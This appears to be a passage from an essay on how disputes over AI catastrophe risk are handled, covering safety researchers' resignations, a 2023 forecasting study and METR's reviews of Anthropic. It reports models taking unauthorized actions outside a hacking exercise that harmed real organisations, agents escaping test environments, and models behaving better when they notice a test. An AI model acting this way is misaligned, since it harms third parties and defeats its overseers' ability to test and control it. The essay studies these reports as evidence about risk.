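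Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his estimate that the chance of this happening within the next decade is more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that the company's more senior employees are generally more worried.

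Coxon's announcement didn't include a probability of his own, so his estimate may differ from Hubinger's, but they didn't argue about that in public. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, while Hubinger believed Anthropic was "trying its best". This disagreement was partly about what Anthropic would do in the future. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

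A researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% may have reason to stay at an AI company or to resign, depending on how much difference one person's presence makes, which nobody surveyed. Believing that a careful employee can make the company's models safer is a reason to stay, and a stronger one if the risk is higher, but a researcher who thinks safety staff mostly make a reckless race look respectable has a reason to leave.

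Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. This matters because critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he may still gain if the industry's value rises. But giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he is right about the danger.

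The resignation probably gave little leverage over Anthropic, since a large company can replace someone who has been there for four months. It had much more effect outside the company, where more than 100 million people saw the post within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Hinton, who is far better known, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risk.

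Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because Americans had turned against the data centers AI companies were building. He also warns that people tend to believe a claim they keep hearing, whether or not it is true. A hundred million views therefore don't make Coxon's warning more credible than Leike's.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes Coxon's warning as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger endorsed it in his reply. Readers could have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but Hubinger still worked at the company, and his job was to work on the problem. Coxon's exit and Hubinger's voice strengthened each other, as exit and voice had in East Germany in 1989.

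Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the resignation may have publicized his plans more than it changed them.

### Christiano joins the board

On September 9, the day Hubinger replied to Coxon, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The foundation is the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). There he helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He later worked on AI safety for the US government.

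His public statement was nearly as bleak as Coxon's. He saw a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", and he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining OpenAI because he thought it could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior and results they could check.

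Christiano sits on the foundation's safety and security committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. These roles give him more formal influence than Hubinger or Coxon had, but directors also have reasons to be tactful. One LessWrong commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* advised readers to assume that Christiano had softened his tone because of his new position.

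If so, it didn't last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that in November the board member also called on AI labs to stop their work on algorithms "right now". The labs have continued that work, so his appointment hasn't yet led to the change he most wants.

Christiano's estimate is hard to compare with Hubinger's. Christiano gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover in a single year, whereas a 10% risk spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years is only about 1% a year. But Hubinger said *more than* 10%, and he meant the death of all humans, which might not follow a takeover. Christiano still seems at least as worried as Hubinger, and he responded by joining an AI company's board.

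### Agreeing on conduct without agreeing on risk

People who disagree about the risk can still jointly criticize a company's behavior. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

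More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, has put the chance of doom above 80%, while the psychologist Steven Pinker, who signed, has long been skeptical of such fears. Agreement on a probability can hardly be why people signed. Some signers agreed about Anthropic despite disagreeing about the danger, unlike Coxon and Hubinger, who had agreed about the danger but disagreed about Anthropic.

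Employees had tried a friendlier kind of collective voice in July. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wanted help slowing a race their own employers were in. The request didn't require any company to stop first, which probably made it easier for senior people to sign.

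### What exit, rival programs and voice have changed

| Who | What they dispute | Course taken | Visible effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | Estimates are too high | Voice | A warning about selection, with no measured effect on estimates |
| Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | Estimates are too high | Voice, from their own company | A detailed rebuttal, but no agreed test |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Estimates are too high, and the policies are wrong | Voice, from a university | An alternative forecast and set of policies |
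| Yudkowsky and Soares | Estimates are too low | Rival program at MIRI, and voice | A book that gave critics a definite case to answer |
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI's conduct | Exit, then a rival company | More safety research, and another competitor |
| Coxon | Conduct of both companies | Exit, with voice | Wide public attention |
| Hubinger | Whether anyone has an adequate plan | Voice from inside | Made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss |
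| Christiano | The industry's conduct | Voice from a board seat | None yet |
| Signers of the November statement | Anthropic's conduct | Voice | Public criticism from people with very different estimates |

Anthropic, the rival company, has had the largest effect. Its founders quit OpenAI and started it in 2021, and they have long presented it as the more responsible of the two. It now employs Hubinger, Marks and many other safety researchers. But it also competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models, so its founders' departure over safety helped create the race that Coxon later quit. Smolin's move to the Perimeter Institute carried no such risk, because a second group working on quantum gravity doesn't endanger anyone.

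Everyone whose departure drew public attention was worried about the danger. Someone who decides that the danger is small has less reason to announce it and may just take a better-paid job. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start a company rather than in protest. Any count of famous resignations will therefore miss most of the people who leave because they think the estimates are too high.

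Nobody in the table has clearly moved a catastrophe estimate. The clearest correction came from a much smaller dispute, over a report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. In the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the share and the probability are different. For example, someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not. In November 2025 the institute changed the report to match the question it had asked.

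## Which of these features could work for disagreement over AI catastrophe?

Some features that made dissent productive in the older fields would be easy to copy. A donor can pay a dissenter's salary, and a journal can require authors to answer objections. But the dispute over AI catastrophe differs from the older ones in ways that could make those features less effective.

### How the dispute over AI differs

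Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens can't serve as the test. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If the ten years pass without one, the worried researcher had thought that 90% likely and the skeptic 99.9% likely, so the evidence favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.11. Someone who initially found them equally credible would now think the skeptic about 53% likely to be right, having learned far less than geologists did from one polar wander path.

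Geologists also had half a century to argue about drift, but findings about AI can go out of date before they are published. When METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's models in November, it assessed the models of July 15, almost four months earlier. Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

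Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembers policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Such pressure would make published research too reassuring. But the companies also face accusations of exaggerating the danger, so outsiders don't know which way to correct for the conflict of interest.

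An error in either direction could also do much more harm than geologists' mistake about continental drift. If the skeptics are wrong, there may be nobody left to correct them. If the worried side is wrong and governments stop AI development on its advice, people will go without whatever medicines and other benefits the technology would have produced. Precautions can be worthwhile even if the estimated risk is low, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives.

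### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

None of the four older fields ran a full adversarial collaboration, but researchers have tried one on AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls.

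| | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
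| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's drop from 25% to 20% overstates how persuasive the discussion was. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

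Despite their different headline estimates, both sides expected very powerful AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm eventually. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The participants also wrote down which events would change their minds, something NuSI's founders never did for their diet trials. One of the strongest of these "cruxes", as the institute calls them, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The worried group's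 other main cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux for either group.

One reason a single question closes so little of the gap is mathematical. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise an estimate should already have raised it, so the estimates that would follow a yes and a no, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is, must average to the present one. In an invented example, a worried forecaster at 20% thinks a yes is 60% likely and would move to 25% after a yes or 12.5% after a no. A skeptic at 0.12% thinks a yes is 20% likely and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. A no narrows the gap from 19.9 points to about 12.5, but a yes widens it to 24.6, even though it raises both estimates. If the two agreed on how likely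 a yes was, they couldn't expect the gap to shrink on average.

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to say which group forecast better, but some evidence on the main crux has begun to arrive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risk that agents inside these companies start operating without permission. Models then broke out of their testing environments in the summer's incidents. Whether such events satisfy the crux depends on its wording. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's study, a reader pointed out that one possible criterion, infiltrating secured private computing clusters and running in a decentralized way, was much harder to meet than the rest. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into one company's computers might satisfy a loose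 version of the question but not that criterion.

The study was small, and its participants were arguing about much weaker models than today's. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement chose the worried experts. Both the worried experts and the skeptics said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable, but if everyone takes cues from everyone else, a few early opinions can be counted many times over, as they were in the marble experiments.

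Even so, this is the most useful format anyone has tried in this dispute. The skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates now would be easy, and would show whether the events of 2026 have changed the skeptics' estimates.

### Is the case for catastrophe as untestable as string theory?

Barnett and his colleagues call the case for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable. Critics of string theory make a similar complaint, since the theory survived when physicists found no evidence of supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider.

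The best reply is that AI companies produce a stronger model every few months and anyone with access can observe what it does, whereas no physicist can build an accelerator powerful enough to reveal a string. The worried group in the 2023 study also accepted a test its view could fail, since its members said they would be less worried if years of further progress brought no sign of the dangerous abilities in the main crux.

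Events in 2026 provided some tests of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

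Anthropic had found similar behavior in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress in writing such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this position.

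A misconfiguration can't explain what happened in the British test, because the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security but also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So within weeks, observation had provided evidence against the most comforting explanation.

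But the incidents test only part of the argument for catastrophe. The participants in the 2023 study disagreed about when AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. When a model harms strangers to finish a hacking exercise, that is some evidence about the goals AI will develop, although the model isn't seeking power for its own sake. The companies' reactions are a little evidence about how society will respond, but none of this shows whether an AI could kill everyone.

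Both camps can therefore fit the events into their existing views. These events include the earlier escapes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) traces back to agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. Nine bad runs out of 43 can't show which view is right unless each side says in advance what rate of bad runs it expects from the next model.

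Good behavior is even harder to interpret. In a review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that a model may notice it is being tested, which would weaken the results. A model that notices may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result in a safety test is weaker evidence than a bad one. Climate scientists don't have this problem with thermometers.

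### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Christy and Spencer's opponents could correct the satellite record because they had the same raw readings. AI companies own most of the evidence about their models, so an outside critic needs their permission to see it. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between March and November 2026 and agreed with the company's main conclusion every time.

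| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| March | Risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident |
| May | Risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Agreed, but because of later evidence |
| October | Risk from misalignment, as of July, is low | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
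| November | Risk from automated research is low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

The October review shows that people can agree a risk is low but disagree about why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, partly because of its tests and its experience with earlier models, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the milder kinds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied much less on either argument. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

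The reason for a risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If today's models are safe because training gave them good aims, stronger models trained the same way may be safe too, but if they are safe because they are too weak to do much damage, that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve. Anthropic had also become less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that its misalignment rating had gone from "very low" to "low". It adds that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models now scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

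The reviews have corrected some errors. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. It also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Preparing for outside review helped too. Anthropic had found its first three hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered that its search had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

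The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. That month it agreed to much closer scrutiny, which Abdullahi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This gave METR wider access but didn't let the public see much more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

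Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

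METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's evidence is a point in its favor, but readers can't easily tell whether it has been too generous about the conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. Cotra, who has investigated an AI incident for METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify. She adds that outside scientists stand to gain much less from fast progress than company employees do. Some details will have to stay secret, but without more of the evidence, readers of METR's reports have to trust METR's judgment instead of the company's.

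### Who could assess the whole dispute?

METR's reviews each cover one company. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues for something closer to the IPCC. Researchers already produce evidence about AI and a few groups summarize it, but Bommasani says no established process helps scientists agree on what the evidence means. He suggests that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, take this on. It had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 and already runs a large review system.

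The proposal borrows from the IPCC's way of handling disagreement. IPCC authors discuss a question until they reach reasoned agreement, without voting. If they can't agree, they can describe more than one interpretation or use standard terms tied to stated likelihoods. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, but thinks rules like its existing conflict-of-interest rules for paper review would be enough. That seems optimistic, since the companies would have much more at stake in an official consensus on AI policy than in whether a paper is accepted.

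The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known summary of the evidence so far. Its first full edition, in 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report may cite work that hasn't been peer reviewed, chosen partly for how openly that work discusses its own limitations and opposing views. The 2025 edition describes a range of expert opinion on losing control of AI, without choosing a single number. Some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

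That is a fair way to record the disagreement, but a government can't learn from it what evidence would change each group's mind. The report could add something like the cruxes from the 2023 study, with each group's forecasts beside them. A later edition could then record who had been right. For now, this would be more useful than a consensus estimate, which might hide the disagreement before anyone had resolved it.

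Any such body would have trouble keeping up. Bommasani says the 2025 report took more than a hundred people many months. It would also have to stay out of politics, and he doubts that the international AI summits can. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about threats to humanity as a whole, but her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety.

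### Has AI safety cut itself off from its critics?

Much of the research on AI safety takes place at companies and at nonprofits that depend on a small circle of donors. Transformer argues that by building their own institutions outside universities, safety researchers lost some of the scrutiny that academic science provides. Many of them live, work and socialize in a few places in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One donor, Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

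Separation from mainstream research also has practical drawbacks. Researchers who study language with computers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. Other scientists compare research on "scheming" by AI systems to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. The computer scientist David Krueger reported that safety researchers gave him three reasons for not publishing at mainstream conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Researchers who talk only to their collaborators are unlikely to hear the strongest objections to their work.

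The researchers can fairly answer that universities didn't want them. Krueger says until quite recently most academics dismissed their field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares that suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them to a religion. Universities also can't afford to train the most advanced models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

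This explains why safety researchers set up a rival program, much as Smolin did at the Perimeter Institute, but it doesn't show that they don't need critics. The original obstacle is much smaller now. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to one well-known training program have risen about twentyfold in three years. Safety researchers could keep publishing quickly online and also send their main results to conferences where skeptical reviewers would read them.

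Universities can also support people who think the danger is exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor already work at one, and neither AI companies nor safety donors decide whether they keep their jobs. Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for funding the 2023 study, in which skeptics spent far more time than the worried experts did. But one eight-week project does little to correct the imbalance of effort that Sempere complained about.
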